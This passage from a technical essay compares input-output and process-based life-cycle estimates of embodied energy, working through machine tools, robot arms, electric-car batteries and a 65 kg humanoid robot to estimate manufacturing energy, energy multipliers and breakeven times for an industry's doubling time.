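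Prices cause a related problem. The tables record money, so $100 of electricity counts as the same amount of energy whether an aluminium smelter or a travel agency buys it. Smelters usually pay much less per kilowatt-hour, so the tables undercount their energy use. Lenzen largely avoided this by replacing dollars with joules in the rows for fuels and electricity, but he couldn't do the same for most manufactured goods. In the two-industry example, a machine that costs $20 per kilogram is assigned 300 MJ/kg, twice as much as one that costs $10, even if the extra money paid for a patent.

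Most national tables also treat imports as if domestic factories had made them. Australian car plants did a lot of assembly work, which took about 4 MJ per Australian dollar, while the vehicles and parts the country imported probably took about 12. Using the domestic figure for the imports would miss about two thirds of their energy. Liu and colleagues found a similar risk for the United States and South Korea, where domestic production of most machinery was cleaner than the global supply chain.

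The tables are also out of date by the time analysts use them. In a paper accepted in late 2025, Liu and colleagues had to use 2017 data (2015 for Japan) to get enough detail. Some process datasets may be even older, at more than 15 years, according to the University of Freiburg's *A note on the differences between process based LCA and MRIO* (2018).

Random errors in an input-output table partly cancel when an analyst adds up thousands of entries. Lenzen estimated that individual entries in the Australian table were mostly off by 20–80%, but the total energy intensities by only about 10–20%. Truncation errors in a process count don't cancel, because every missing input makes the total smaller. He concluded that input-output analysis is more accurate than even a three-round process count for finished manufactures, raw-material extraction and services, but less accurate for energy supply,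 transport and basic manufacturing.

### When the two methods disagree

Truncation alone would make process databases give lower figures than input-output tables. Steubing, de Koning and colleagues (2022), in *How do carbon footprints from LCA and EEIOA databases compare?*, matched products in ecoinvent, a process database, with those in EXIOBASE, an input-output database. For more than half of the products, the two carbon footprints differed by more than a factor of two. The figures agreed best for energy, manufacturing and agriculture.

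For machinery, Liu and colleagues found that most ecoinvent figures were higher than the input-output ones. The ecoinvent figures also had almost no correlation with those in the national tables, so a machine's emissions in one source barely help predict its emissions in the other.

This surprising result doesn't show that truncation is harmless. The comparison required dividing ecoinvent's emissions per machine by a price. About 54% of the prices were estimated from the cost of inputs, without labour, overheads or profit, and a price that is too low makes emissions per euro too high. Some ecoinvent entries were also implausible. One, for a scandium compound in fuel cells, had higher emissions per euro than burning coal, and a later version of the database cut it by about 78%. The comparison mainly shows that for machinery, errors in prices and source data can be larger than truncation errors.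 A single published figure for a machine could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### Hybrid methods, and a dispute about popcorn

Hybrid methods try to combine the detail of process data with the coverage of input-output tables. In the most common version, the analyst starts with a process count, looks up what the industry normally buys, adds whatever the count left out, and removes anything that would be counted twice. Agez and colleagues report that doing this for whole databases raised the average climate impact of a product by 14–32%.

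A higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, tested this with an imaginary economy that produces corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn. They made up all the numbers, so they knew the right answer. They counted carbon dioxide, but the arithmetic for energy is the same.

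| Method | CO₂ per kg of popcorn | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete process data | 3.55 kg | none |
| Process data without corn | 2.36 kg | −34% |
| Input-output table that merges corn and wheat | 5.84 kg | +64% |
| Hybrid that fills in corn from the merged table | 5.87 kg | +65% |

The hybrid was less accurate than the incomplete count because it used the average for all agriculture, and wheat caused far more emissions than corn. That average gave corn 7.03 kg of CO₂ per kilogram, when the right figure was 2.39. When Yang and colleagues gave wheat the same direct emissions as corn, the hybrid was more accurate than the incomplete count.

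Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accepted the mathematics but argued that no real economy resembles the popcorn economy. Its industries buy very little from each other, and its dominant eigenvalue is only 0.12. The real economies they checked ranged from 0.39 for Rwanda to 0.82 for Italy, with the United States at 0.71. At 0.12, the contributions from successive rounds of suppliers shrink so quickly that ignoring the third and later rounds loses less than 1% of the total. In a version with stronger links between the industries, the same omission lost about 41%. They showed that the hybrid's error came mostly from merging two very different crops.

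The eigenvalues are the strongest part of the reply. Its modified economy is less convincing, because at Yang and colleagues' prices the energy industry spends $1.43 on inputs for every dollar of energy it sells. The percentage errors in the accepted manuscript also don't match the totals printed with them.

The two sides agree that process counts in real economies probably miss a lot, and that filling a gap with an industry average helps if the missing item is reasonably typical of its industry. For a machine, averages should work well enough for the many small inputs that nobody measured, such as warehousing, repairs and packaging, but they are a poor substitute for data on the main inputs. An average for "electronics", for example, could be badly wrong for the particular chips in a robot.

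Perkins and Suh took a published process count for a jacket and filled in omitted inputs worth at least 0.1% of production costs. This raised the jacket's estimated emissions by 38%, while the relative spread of the results stayed at 3–4%. That spread leaves out some uncertainties, including the jacket's price, and a narrow spread doesn't prove that the new estimate is more accurate.

### The factories themselves

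Both methods often leave out the energy used to build the factories and machines that make a product. Input-output tables omit it because of how statisticians classify purchases. Steel that a carmaker buys and uses within the year counts as an input to cars, but a welding robot that lasts ten years counts as investment, which the tables list separately, like household spending. The energy used to make the robot is therefore not counted in the cars' total. *Dynamic Models of Fixed Capital Stocks and Their Application in Industrial Ecology* (Pauliuk, Wood and Hertwich, 2015) describes such models as snapshots, typically of one year, that cover flows of materials and energy but not equipment or buildings.

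*Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models* (Södersten, Wood and Hertwich, 2018) attributes nearly 30% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to making capital goods, the long-lasting products, such as buildings and machines, that producers use to make other things. Most input-output models leave out the use of capital, even though Americans invest about a fifth of GDP in it each year, according to *Method for endogenizing capital in the United States Environmentally‐Extended Input‐Output model* (Miller, Berrill and colleagues, 2019).

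Process studies vary more in what they count. Ecoinvent assumes that a solar cell factory makes 40 million square metres of cells over its life, so it assigns each square metre one forty-millionth of the factory's impact. But the original jacket study generally left out the manufacture of machinery and equipment.

To include capital in an input-output calculation, analysts add a second table, K, of the capital goods each industry uses up per dollar of sales:

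m = q × (I − A − K)⁻¹

If both industries in the two-industry example also wear out $0.10 of machinery per dollar of sales, the equations become x = 12 + 0.4x + 0.3y and y = 3 + 0.3x + 0.4y. The embodied energy of materials rises from 25 to 30 MJ per dollar, and that of machinery rises by a third, from 15 to 20. In real data, Liu and colleagues report that including capital raises carbon footprints by 7–48%. They also cite increases of up to 25% for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 30–60% for other countries.

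### What this does to the doubling time

The doubling-time formula already counts factories in the stock that has to double, so e should exclude capital. In the two-industry example, e is therefore 15 MJ per dollar, not 20. The wear rate d separately accounts for replacing worn-out machines. Economists also keep the capital stock separate from the yearly flow of inputs when they compute growth rates from input-output tables, which a later section covers.

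Truncation does matter, because the industry has to supply the energy for the missing inputs. The table below uses the first section's example, with a payback time of one year, machines at 100 MJ/kg and 10 W/kg, and everything reinvested. It shows the true minimum doubling time if a process count had missed part of the energy.

| Share of the true energy missed | Missed in machines only | Missed in machines and power plants |
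|---|---|---|
| None | 333 days | 333 days |
| 20% | 353 days | 417 days |
| 30% | 368 days | 476 days |
| 50% | 414 days | 667 days |

In this example, leaving out some of the machines' embodied energy changes the minimum doubling time little, because the power plants account for most of that time. If the counts for the machines and the power plants both miss half the energy, the calculated minimum is half as long as it should be.

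An undercount of embodied energy still gives a valid floor on doubling time, since an industry that can't double in less than 667 days can't double in less than 333 either. An overcount is riskier because it could rule out doubling times that are actually possible. Input-output figures might overcount because they include everything today's companies buy, and a fully automated industry wouldn't need some of it, such as advertising. It would still need transport, repairs and a great deal of computing. It is safer to calculate the floor twice, using a process count as the low estimate of e and an input-output or hybrid figure as the high one.

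## How much energy is added between refined metal and a finished machine?

The energy multiplier is the embodied energy of a finished machine divided by the embodied energy of the refined materials in it. If the iron, steel and copper in a machine took 25 MJ/kg to refine and the finished machine took 50 MJ/kg in total, the multiplier is 2. Published totals for machines can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the energy to refine most metals is known much more accurately. Adding the energy of each later step to that of the refined metal is therefore a useful check on the totals.

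For one kilogram of finished machine:

e = b + l × c + w

Here b is the energy used to refine the materials in the machine, l is the mass of metal lost along the way, in kilograms, and c is the energy needed to replace each lost kilogram. The last term, w, covers everything else, including casting, machining, assembly, factory heating, transport and suppliers' work on bought-in parts. It excludes the energy used to build the workshops, which the doubling-time formula counts separately. The multiplier is e/b.

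### Metal that never reaches the machine

Milling turns part of a steel block into chips, and stamping leaves part of the sheet unused. *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery* (Hertwich and Jiang, 2025) cites an estimate that production removes or spills 40–60% of the metal used to make parts. At a 50% loss, a shop buys two kilograms of metal for every kilogram it ships.

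The energy needed to make up for that loss depends on where the offcuts go. Replacing them with new steel from ore takes another 22 MJ per kilogram at an average blast-furnace plant, while sending them straight back to an electric furnace takes only about 6 MJ per kilogram for remelting. The table shows how much each option adds to the energy of a steel part, not counting energy used in the shop.

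| Share of metal lost | Lost per kg of finished part | Multiplier, replaced from ore | Multiplier, remelted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 kg | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0.67 kg | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 2.5 | 1.4 |

An industry that makes its own steel would presumably remelt its offcuts, which, unlike scrap from old machines, don't become scarce when growth is fast. Some fine chips burn during remelting and mixed alloys contaminate each other, but the last column is still closer to the energy a self-contained industry would use.

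According to the estimate that Hertwich and Jiang cite, only 10% of the metal used to make a part is needed for its function. The rest includes metal lost in production and extra metal in parts that designers made heavier than necessary. Making those parts lighter might not change the multiplier much, but a lighter machine that does the same job has a higher specific power, which shortens its breakeven time.

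### Why slow processes use so much energy

Cutting metal takes little energy. In *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes*, Gutowski and Sekulic (2011) estimate that the work per unit volume needed to shear off a chip is about 1.5 times the metal's yield strength (the stress at which it deforms permanently). For a steel with a yield strength of 700 megapascals, that is about 0.13 MJ per kilogram of chips. Friction between the tool and the chip roughly doubles it to 0.27 MJ/kg, near the bottom of the 0.26–1.15 MJ/kg range they give for steels. Cutting even the hardest of these steels takes only about a twentieth as much energy as making it. Cast iron takes 0.14–0.69 MJ/kg to cut.

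The machine around the tool uses far more. Coolant pumps, hydraulics and the control computer run whether or not the tool is touching metal. On one car-industry machining line, cutting accounted for at most 14.8% of the electricity. Gutowski and Sekulic, whose chapter builds on a 2009 paper by Gutowski and colleagues, describe this with a simple equation:

energy per kilogram = P₀/R + k

P₀ is the idle power, R is the mass processed per unit of time, and k is the energy the physical process itself needs per unit of mass. The next table applies the equation to a machine that has an idle power of 5 kilowatts and cuts steel at k = 0.7 MJ/kg.

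| Steel removed per hour | Idle load, MJ/kg | Total, MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 kg | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 kg | 18 | 19 |
| 0.1 kg | 180 | 181 |

The same milling machine moves down the table when it switches from roughing out a shape to finishing its surface.

Gutowski and Sekulic found that the equation explains most of the differences between 26 manufacturing processes. Many processes draw between 5 and 50 kilowatts, but the rates at which they handle material differ by up to ten orders of magnitude, so energy per kilogram rises almost in proportion as the rate falls. Above about 10 kg an hour, energy per kilogram levels off at 1–10 MJ/kg. At the slow end, one machine for depositing thin glass films in chip-making used 50 MJ of electricity to lay down 1.6 grams, or about 32,000 MJ/kg. A lathe's electronics go through processes like that, though they make up very little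 of its mass.

Furnaces also use energy while idle. An induction furnace melts iron with an electric current induced by a surrounding coil. Foundries use 2.1–3.6 MJ of electricity per kilogram of iron melted, but the iron absorbs only about 1.3 MJ/kg as heat. Gutowski and Sekulic attribute the highest figures partly to furnaces that run below their best rate, such as one that keeps iron molten through a weekend without production. A factory that ran day and night would avoid some of this waste without any new technology.

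The table below gives the main hot processes, in delivered MJ per kilogram. The forging and hardening figures are rounded engineering estimates.

| Process | Heat the metal absorbs | Energy the furnace uses |
|---|---|---|
| Melting iron for casting | 1.3 | 2.1–3.6 |
| Heating steel to about 1,200 °C for forging | 0.8 | 2–5 |
| Heating steel to about 900 °C for hardening | 0.6 | 1–4 |

A foundry uses more energy than its furnace alone. Some iron solidifies in the channels that feed the mould, and the foundry has to cut it off and melt it again. The foundry also uses energy to make sand moulds and run large fans. A reasonable range for the foundry's total is about 5–12 MJ per kilogram of rough casting.

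### Assembly, buildings and bought-in parts

A machine tool, a powered machine that shapes metal, has tens of thousands of parts, according to Today's Medical Developments. Its builder buys many of them, including motors, bearings and controls, so the energy used to make them appears on other companies' energy bills.

American machinery makers used 204 trillion British thermal units (215 million gigajoules) of energy on site in 2006, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Slightly more than half was electricity. Dividing by their sales of roughly $330 billion gives about 0.65 MJ per dollar. At that rate, a machine that sells for $10–20 per kilogram takes about 7–13 MJ/kg to build, including machining the builder does itself but not the work of outside foundries and forges.

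Some of this energy keeps the building suitable for workers. *Environmental Analysis of Milling Machine Tool Use in Various Manufacturing Environments* compared two milling machines in a community workshop, a job shop and a commercial plant. Cutting, lighting and the building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning accounted for most of the environmental impact of using the machines, and transporting them added little. A factory without workers could run without lighting, although precision machining would still need a steady temperature.

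### What the two counting methods imply

Process studies can give a multiplier that is too low. *The life cycle climate impacts of industry-specific machinery technologies* (Arias-Castillo and Viere, 2026) reviewed 86 assessments of industrial machinery and found that several simplified or omitted the manufacturing stage and the metal lost during it. A study that omits both will always have a multiplier of 1. Carmakers have examined their products more closely, and process studies of cars typically find that making and assembling the parts adds a third to a half to the energy of the materials.

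Arias-Castillo and Viere also report emissions per kilogram of machine. The highest category median was 13.7 kg of CO₂-equivalent, about six times the emissions from a kilogram of blast-furnace steel. That difference can't be attributed to manufacturing alone, because the category includes vacuum evaporators and industrial robots, which contain materials with higher emissions than plain steel.

Input-output tables include the steps that process studies skip. Hertwich and Jiang used a detailed US table for 2012 to split the carbon footprint of six kinds of machinery into materials, energy, other inputs, direct emissions and capital. The last column below is the footprint without capital, which the doubling-time formula requires leaving out, divided by the materials share.

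| Machinery | Materials, % of footprint | Other non-capital, % of footprint | Total ÷ materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial moulds | 46 | 45 | 2.0 |
| Tools, dies and fixtures | 54 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Machine tools | 53 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Other metalworking machinery | 50 | 38 | 1.8 |
| General-purpose machinery | 62 | 26 | 1.4 |
| Material-handling equipment | 50 | 39 | 1.8 |

These ratios understate the energy multiplier from refined metal to finished machine, because they compare total energy with the energy in all the materials companies bought, including metal that ended up as chips. For machine tools, the total is 1.7 times the energy in the materials bought. That is about 2.8 times the energy in the machine's own materials if 40% of the metal is lost, and about 4.2 times if 60% is lost. If offcuts are counted only at the energy needed to remelt them, these figures fall to about 2.3 and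 3.1.

The estimates are probably too high for an industry that starts from ore, for two reasons. First, more than half of American steel comes from scrap, which lowers the footprint of the materials and raises the share of everything else. Second, the shares are of carbon emissions rather than energy. In 2012 American grid electricity emitted more CO₂ per delivered megajoule than blast-furnace steelmaking did, so workshop electricity counts for more in a carbon footprint than in a total of delivered energy.

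Converting the same footprint to emissions per kilogram requires a price. Machine tools caused 401 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent per million dollars, which falls to about 0.36 kg per dollar if capital is excluded. At an assumed $20 per kilogram, that is 7 kg per kilogram of machine, about three times the emissions from blast-furnace steel. The ratio is a little over two at $15 and nearly five at $30.

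The two methods therefore differ mainly on lost metal and the work of suppliers. Process studies have better data on the materials in a machine, and input-output tables are more complete on what happened to those materials afterwards. Many process figures for machinery were higher in the earlier comparison, but this doesn't contradict the pattern, because that comparison depended heavily on estimated prices.

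### A one-tonne machine tool, step by step

CECIMO's *Factsheet on Sustainable Manufacturing* (2022), from the European machine tool association, describes machine tools as largely cast iron, welded steel and other metals. The bill of materials below, for a small milling machine, is an assumption consistent with that description. The energies are typical delivered values, using the blast-furnace steel value for cast iron and 80 MJ/kg for plastics.

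| Material | Mass | Energy per kg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron (bed, column, table) | 600 kg | 22 MJ | 13.2 GJ |
| Steel (shafts, gears, screws, covers) | 300 kg | 22 MJ | 6.6 GJ |
| Aluminium | 40 kg | 85 MJ | 3.4 GJ |
| Copper | 30 kg | 30 MJ | 0.9 GJ |
| Plastics and rubber | 30 kg | 80 MJ | 2.4 GJ |
| Total | 1,000 kg | 26.5 MJ | 26.5 GJ |

The low case assumes that production loses only 25% of the metal, or 323 kg, because large castings leave the mould close to their final shape, and that the shop remelts this metal at 6 MJ/kg. The high case assumes that production loses 50%, or 970 kg, and replaces it with new metal from ore.

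The losses also add to the energy used in casting and forging, because the shop has to cast and forge the metal that it will later cut away. To make 600 kg of finished castings, the foundry pours 800 kg in the low case and 1,200 kg in the high case. The machining figures follow from the idle-load equation. Removing steel at 10 kg an hour takes about 2.5 MJ/kg. The high case uses 10 MJ/kg to allow for a good deal of slow finishing.

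| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Materials in the machine | 26.5 GJ | 26.5 GJ |
| Lost metal | 1.9 GJ | 24.1 GJ |
| Casting (5 or 12 MJ per kg of rough casting) | 4.0 GJ | 14.4 GJ |
| Forging and heat treatment (3 or 10 MJ per kg of rough steel) | 1.2 GJ | 6.0 GJ |
| Machining | 0.8 GJ | 9.7 GJ |
| Assembly, coating, building services, transport | 3 GJ | 10 GJ |
| Extra energy in bought-in parts | 2 GJ | 10 GJ |
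| Total | 39 GJ | 101 GJ |
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Because the machine weighs one tonne, its total in gigajoules equals its embodied energy in megajoules per kilogram, which is between 39 and 101 MJ/kg. The last two rows before the total are the least certain because they rest on rough allowances, not a parts list. Lost metal accounts for the largest share of the difference between the cases, about 22 of 61 GJ. Making parts closer to their final shape would save energy both by wasting less metal and by leaving less to cast and cut.

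### Which multiplier to use

For ordinary machinery, the evidence supports a multiplier of about 2 to 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4. The low end requires careful casting, fast machining and remelted offcuts. The high end assumes wasteful practice at every step, which is true of few factories. The input-output estimate of 2.3–3.1, with remelting, overlaps the upper part of the central range and is probably somewhat high for an industry that makes its steel from ore.

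Multiplying the example's 26.5 MJ/kg of materials by 2 to 2.5 gives about 53–66 MJ/kg of delivered energy. The middle of that range is roughly 90 MJ/kg in primary energy, assuming electricity makes up a little over half of the energy added after refining, as it does in the EIA data.

The two cases differ by a factor of 2.6, but this uncertainty has a much smaller effect on the doubling time. With the first section's illustrative payback time of one year and specific power of 10 W/kg, the minimum doubling time is 285 days in the low case and 334 days in the high case. The gap in doubling time would be wider for machines that stand idle most of the week and for machines with a lot of electronics, whose slow production steps put them well outside the range for iron and steel.

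## How much energy does it take to make a robot?

Nobody appears to have published a life-cycle study of a humanoid robot, so any estimate has to rely on similar products. Robot arms have the same kind of joints, electric cars have similar metals, motors and batteries, and laptops have similar circuit boards. These products suggest that making a 65 kg humanoid takes about 12 GJ of delivered energy, with a plausible range of 8–19 GJ. A humanoid that draws 1 kW would use that much in three to seven months.

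Engineers have studied the hardware closely, but mostly for cost and performance. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) assesses motors, touch sensors, batteries and reducers (the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force), and includes a cost model. Humanoids have no standard hardware architecture yet, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware*, so a life-cycle study of one model might not apply to another.

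*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) calls concerns about robots' embodied emissions minimal at the current scale of deployment. IEEE RAS's *How Green Is Your Robot?* describes a toolkit that scores robots from 0 to 100 on measures such as carbon footprint and energy efficiency, but its developers haven't settled how to weight the measures, and a score can't be converted into megajoules.

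### Robot arms

The most useful study is *Impact of Cycle Time and Payload of an Industrial Robot* (2021), which covers the UR5, a small arm made by Universal Robots that is light enough to work next to people. Stuhlenmiller, Weyand and colleagues estimated the emissions from making the arm and its controller, then simulated the arm moving 2 kg workpieces between two boxes. They found only two earlier studies that covered a robot system's whole life cycle.

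The manufacturer doesn't publish a parts list, so the mass and materials of each part are estimates. The emissions data come from ecoinvent. The analysis covers the stages from raw materials through a simplified version of manufacturing, but not disposal. The production figure doesn't include the gripper.

| Part of the UR5 | Mass | CO₂-equivalent to make | Per kg of part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large joint modules | 11.1 kg | 156 kg | 14 kg |
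| Three small joint modules | 3.7 kg | 66 kg | 18 kg |
| Structure between the joints | 4.2 kg | 91 kg | 22 kg |
| Controller | 15 kg | 149 kg | 10 kg |
| Total | 33.9 kg | 462 kg | 13.6 kg |

The joints, which contain the motors, brakes, gears and sensors, make up 78% of the arm's mass. The controller has the lowest emissions per kilogram, which is surprising for electronics. Most of its mass may be casing and power supply, or the materials estimate may omit some of the energy used to make its chips.

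Converting these emissions to energy requires assuming how much carbon the supply chain emits per megajoule. Blast-furnace steelmaking emits about 0.10 kg of CO₂ per megajoule of delivered energy, and the German grid electricity in the study emits 0.15 kg. At those rates, making the UR5 took 3.0–4.4 GJ, or about 90–130 MJ/kg. A supply chain that relied on coal power would emit more carbon per megajoule, so the same emissions would correspond to less energy.

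In the simulation, the robot used 6,913 kWh over 36,000 hours of continuous work, an average of 192 W. At that rate, it uses as much energy as it took to make in about six to nine months of running. About half of the power goes to the controller, the brakes and other constant loads. Slowing the robot from one cycle every 6 seconds to one every 12 halves its output but cuts its energy use by less than a fifth.

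#### How much of a robot's footprint comes from use

Electricity accounts for at least 88% of the UR5's emissions over those 36,000 hours. ABB Robotics, a large robot maker, reports from internal studies that electricity use accounts for more than 70% of the footprint of its customers' robots.

Part of the difference could come from working hours. If the UR5 worked 40 hours a week for the same four years and was switched off the rest of the time, its use share would fall to about two thirds, although the energy needed to make it wouldn't change. Arias-Castillo and Viere likewise found that use dominates the footprint of most industrial machinery, while manufacturing matters more for machines that stand idle or run on clean electricity. For the doubling-time formula, the energy needed to make the robot and its average power are more useful than either percentage.

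The high share from the use phase helps explain why so few makers study manufacturing. *Grønne effektkæder i robotindustrien*, a University of Southern Denmark report on green supply chains in the robot industry, advises machine builders to focus even more on how efficiently their robots use resources in operation. Arias-Castillo and Viere collected 86 machinery assessments, 46 of which covered mining, quarrying and construction machines. Still, they found that a machine's mass was the best predictor of its manufacturing emissions, which gives some support to scaling up from a 34 kg robot to a 65 kg one.

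### Electric cars without the battery

A car is more like a humanoid robot than a lathe is, because it contains light metals, plastics, motors and wiring. The breakdown below is an assumption for a mid-sized electric car that weighs 1,300 kg without its battery. It uses the same delivered energies as before, plus 15 MJ/kg for glass.

| Material | Mass | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 800 kg | 17.6 GJ |
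| Aluminium | 200 kg | 17.0 GJ |
| Plastics and rubber | 200 kg | 16.0 GJ |
| Copper | 50 kg | 1.5 GJ |
| Glass | 50 kg | 0.8 GJ |
| Total | 1,300 kg | 52.9 GJ |

Making and assembling a car's parts usually adds a third to a half to the energy used for its materials, which brings the total to 70–79 GJ, or 54–61 MJ/kg. That is close to the figure per kilogram for the machine tool in the previous section, although the car's materials take about 50% more energy per kilogram. Car factories add relatively little energy because they work fast, with presses that stamp a door panel every few seconds.

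Like most process counts, these figures probably leave out some of the suppliers' energy. They also assume that all the metal comes from ore, as nearly all of it would in a fast-growing industry. Today's cars take less energy to make because they contain a good deal of recycled metal.

### Batteries

Analysts usually give a battery's manufacturing energy per kilowatt-hour of storage, and estimates for the factory stage have fallen a lot. Davidsson Kurland's *Energy use for GWh-scale lithium-ion battery production* used public data on two large factories to estimate that they use 50–65 kWh of electricity per kWh of battery, less than earlier studies had found. *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion* (Degen, Winter and colleagues, 2023) modelled a state-of-the-art factory and estimated that it uses 20–29 kWh of electricity and natural gas per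 kWh of battery for cells with nickel-based cathodes, and 37.5 kWh for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, a cheaper type without nickel or cobalt. Both estimates exclude mining and refining.

Three steps use the most energy in a cell factory, apart from its dry rooms:

1. **Coating:** Machines spread a wet paste of battery material onto thin metal foil.
2. **Drying:** Long ovens blow hot air over the foil to evaporate the liquid.
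3. **Formation:** The factory slowly charges and discharges each finished cell for the first time, which builds a protective layer on one of its electrodes.

The dry rooms use more energy than any of these steps. Factories assemble cells in extremely dry air because water reacts with the salt in the battery's electrolyte to produce hydrofluoric acid, which damages the cell. Degen and colleagues assume a dew point (the temperature at which water starts to condense out of the air) of −40 °C. To keep the room that dry, the factory has to supply air with a dew point of −60 °C. Dehumidifiers trap the moisture in an absorbent material and then drive it out with heat.

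A dry room needs nearly the same power whether its production line is full or half empty. Suppose the dehumidifiers draw 10 MW all year, or 87,600 MWh. A factory making 10 GWh of cells a year would then use 8.8 kWh of dry-room energy per kWh of cells. If the same room produced only 1 GWh a year, the figure would be 88 kWh. Early estimates that relied on pilot lines or half-used factories were therefore much higher than estimates for large plants.

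The energy needed to make a battery also depends on the type of cell. Degen and colleagues found that all the lithium-ion cells they studied took 5.2 kWh per square metre of electrode to make. A square metre stores about 0.26 kWh in their best nickel cells but only 0.14 kWh in LFP cells, which accounts for the whole difference in manufacturing energy per kWh of capacity. They expect heat pumps, better drying methods, experience and larger factories to cut the energy needed for LFP cells to about 12.9 kWh per kWh of capacity by 2040, with a range of 8.2–20.1 kWh.

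#### From mine to finished cell

Most of a battery's embodied energy now goes into producing its materials. *Comparative life cycle assessment of lithium-ion, sodium-ion, and solid-state battery cells*, published in 2024, counts energy use from the mine to the factory gate and gives 296–624 kWh of primary energy per kWh of lithium-ion cell capacity. If we assume that electricity makes up 45% of the delivered energy, each delivered megajoule takes about 1.7 MJ of primary energy, so the range is 640–1,340 MJ of delivered energy per kWh of capacity. A higher share of electricity would lower this result.

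Even the LFP factory's 37.5 kWh is only 135 MJ, at most about a fifth of that total. The cells in an electric car's 60 kWh battery add 38–80 GJ, and the high end of that range is as much energy as it takes to make the rest of the car.

### Building up a humanoid

The humanoid in this estimate weighs 65 kg. Its battery stores 2 kWh and weighs 10 kg, and its circuit boards, sensors and motor controllers weigh 3 kg. The other 52 kg is the body, including about 30 kg of actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints. These masses are assumptions based on the UR5's heavy joints and on typical motor designs, because humanoid makers rarely publish a full list of materials.

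| Material in the body | Mass | Energy per kg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (gears, bearings, shafts, motor cores) | 18 kg | 22 MJ | 0.40 GJ |
| Aluminium (frame, joint housings) | 20 kg | 85 MJ | 1.70 GJ |
| Copper (motor windings, cables) | 4 kg | 30 MJ | 0.12 GJ |
| Rare-earth magnets | 2 kg | 200 MJ | 0.40 GJ |
| Plastics and rubber | 8 kg | 80 MJ | 0.64 GJ |
| Total | 52 kg | 63 MJ | 3.26 GJ |

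Aluminium accounts for about half of the energy in the body's materials. The magnets are the least certain entry, because their 200 MJ/kg is a rough engineering figure that could be wrong by a factor of two. They are an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium, which is a rare-earth metal. Rare-earth metals occur mixed together in the same ores and are so alike chemically that refineries need hundreds of steps to separate them.

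The energy multiplier was 2–2.5 for ordinary machinery. A humanoid's materials take more than twice as much energy per kilogram as a machine tool's, so the same amount of casting and machining adds a smaller percentage, which lowers the multiplier. But a humanoid's parts are small and precise, and factories make such parts slowly, which raises the multiplier. The central case uses a multiplier of 2, and the low and high cases use 1.5 and 3.

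The battery figure already includes manufacturing energy, so it needs no multiplier. The electronics are counted as a single item at 1,000 MJ/kg, roughly the figure for a laptop, with a range of 500–2,000 MJ/kg. The next section covers where the energy in electronics goes. The estimate leaves out data-centre computers that might do some of the robot's processing.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
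| Body, after the multiplier | 4.9 GJ | 6.5 GJ | 9.8 GJ |
| Battery | 1.3 GJ | 2.0 GJ | 2.7 GJ |
| Electronics | 1.5 GJ | 3.0 GJ | 6.0 GJ |
| Total | 7.7 GJ | 11.5 GJ | 18.5 GJ |
| Per kilogram of robot | 118 MJ | 177 MJ | 285 MJ |

In the central case, the electronics make up less than 5% of the robot's mass but about a quarter of its embodied energy. They also account for the largest part of the range if the body's multiplier stays fixed. Doubling the magnets' embodied energy would add only 0.8 GJ, and the improvements that Degen and colleagues expect in LFP factories by 2040 would save less than 0.2 GJ.

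### Car, robot arm or laptop?

As a check on this total, the table multiplies each product's energy per kilogram by the humanoid's 55 kg of non-battery mass, then adds 2 GJ for the battery.

| If the humanoid were like | Energy per kg without battery | Whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| An electric car | 54–61 MJ | 5.0–5.4 GJ |
| The UR5 arm and controller | 90–130 MJ | 7.0–9.2 GJ |
| A laptop | about 1,000 MJ | about 57 GJ |

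The car is a good guide to the energy needed to make the humanoid's frame, covers and wiring, but a poor guide to the energy needed for its joints. Much of a car is sheet metal that a press can shape in seconds, while nearly half of this humanoid is actuators, whose gears need accurate grinding. Carmakers also build hundreds of thousands of each model, and no humanoid maker has that experience.

Small production runs can add energy that a list of materials leaves out. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) gives a formula for a robot part's manufacturing footprint that includes failed parts and divides the footprint of the tooling by the number of parts in the batch. As an illustration, 20 tonnes of moulds and dies at 60 MJ/kg would embody 1,200 GJ. That is 1.2 GJ per robot over 1,000 robots, about a tenth of the central estimate, but only 12 MJ per robot over 100,000.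 Tooling that lasts for years belongs with the factory in the doubling-time formula, but a company that changes its design every few months uses up its tooling almost as fast as its materials.

The UR5 is the closest match for a humanoid's joints, and its result overlaps the low end of the humanoid estimate. But that figure is probably too low, because it is based on simplified manufacturing steps and guessed materials. A humanoid also has more sensors than a simple arm, and perhaps a powerful onboard computer.

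The laptop is comparable only to the robot's electronics, so multiplying its energy per kilogram by the whole robot's mass would treat 20 kg of aluminium as circuit boards. Laptops also use much less energy after they are made. Manufacturing accounts for 70–90% of the lifetime carbon footprint of phones and laptops, according to *Junkyard Computing* (2021), because they draw little power and people replace them after a few years. A humanoid that drew 1 kW for five years would use about 158 GJ, so making it would account for only about 7% of its lifetime energy, which is much closer to the UR5's share.

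### How long a humanoid takes to use the energy that made it

Binder assumes that a humanoid draws about 1 kW, which is 86.4 MJ a day. Dividing the three totals by that figure gives breakeven times of 89, 133 and 214 days.

One kilowatt may be high for a robot of this size. It would empty the 2 kWh battery in two hours, and a robot that walked and lifted only some of the time might average half as much. At 500 W, the central breakeven time doubles to 266 days. The longer breakeven time doesn't make the robot any worse, because the lower draw leaves more power for other machines. Which of two robots is better for growth therefore depends on how much work each does as well as on its breakeven time.

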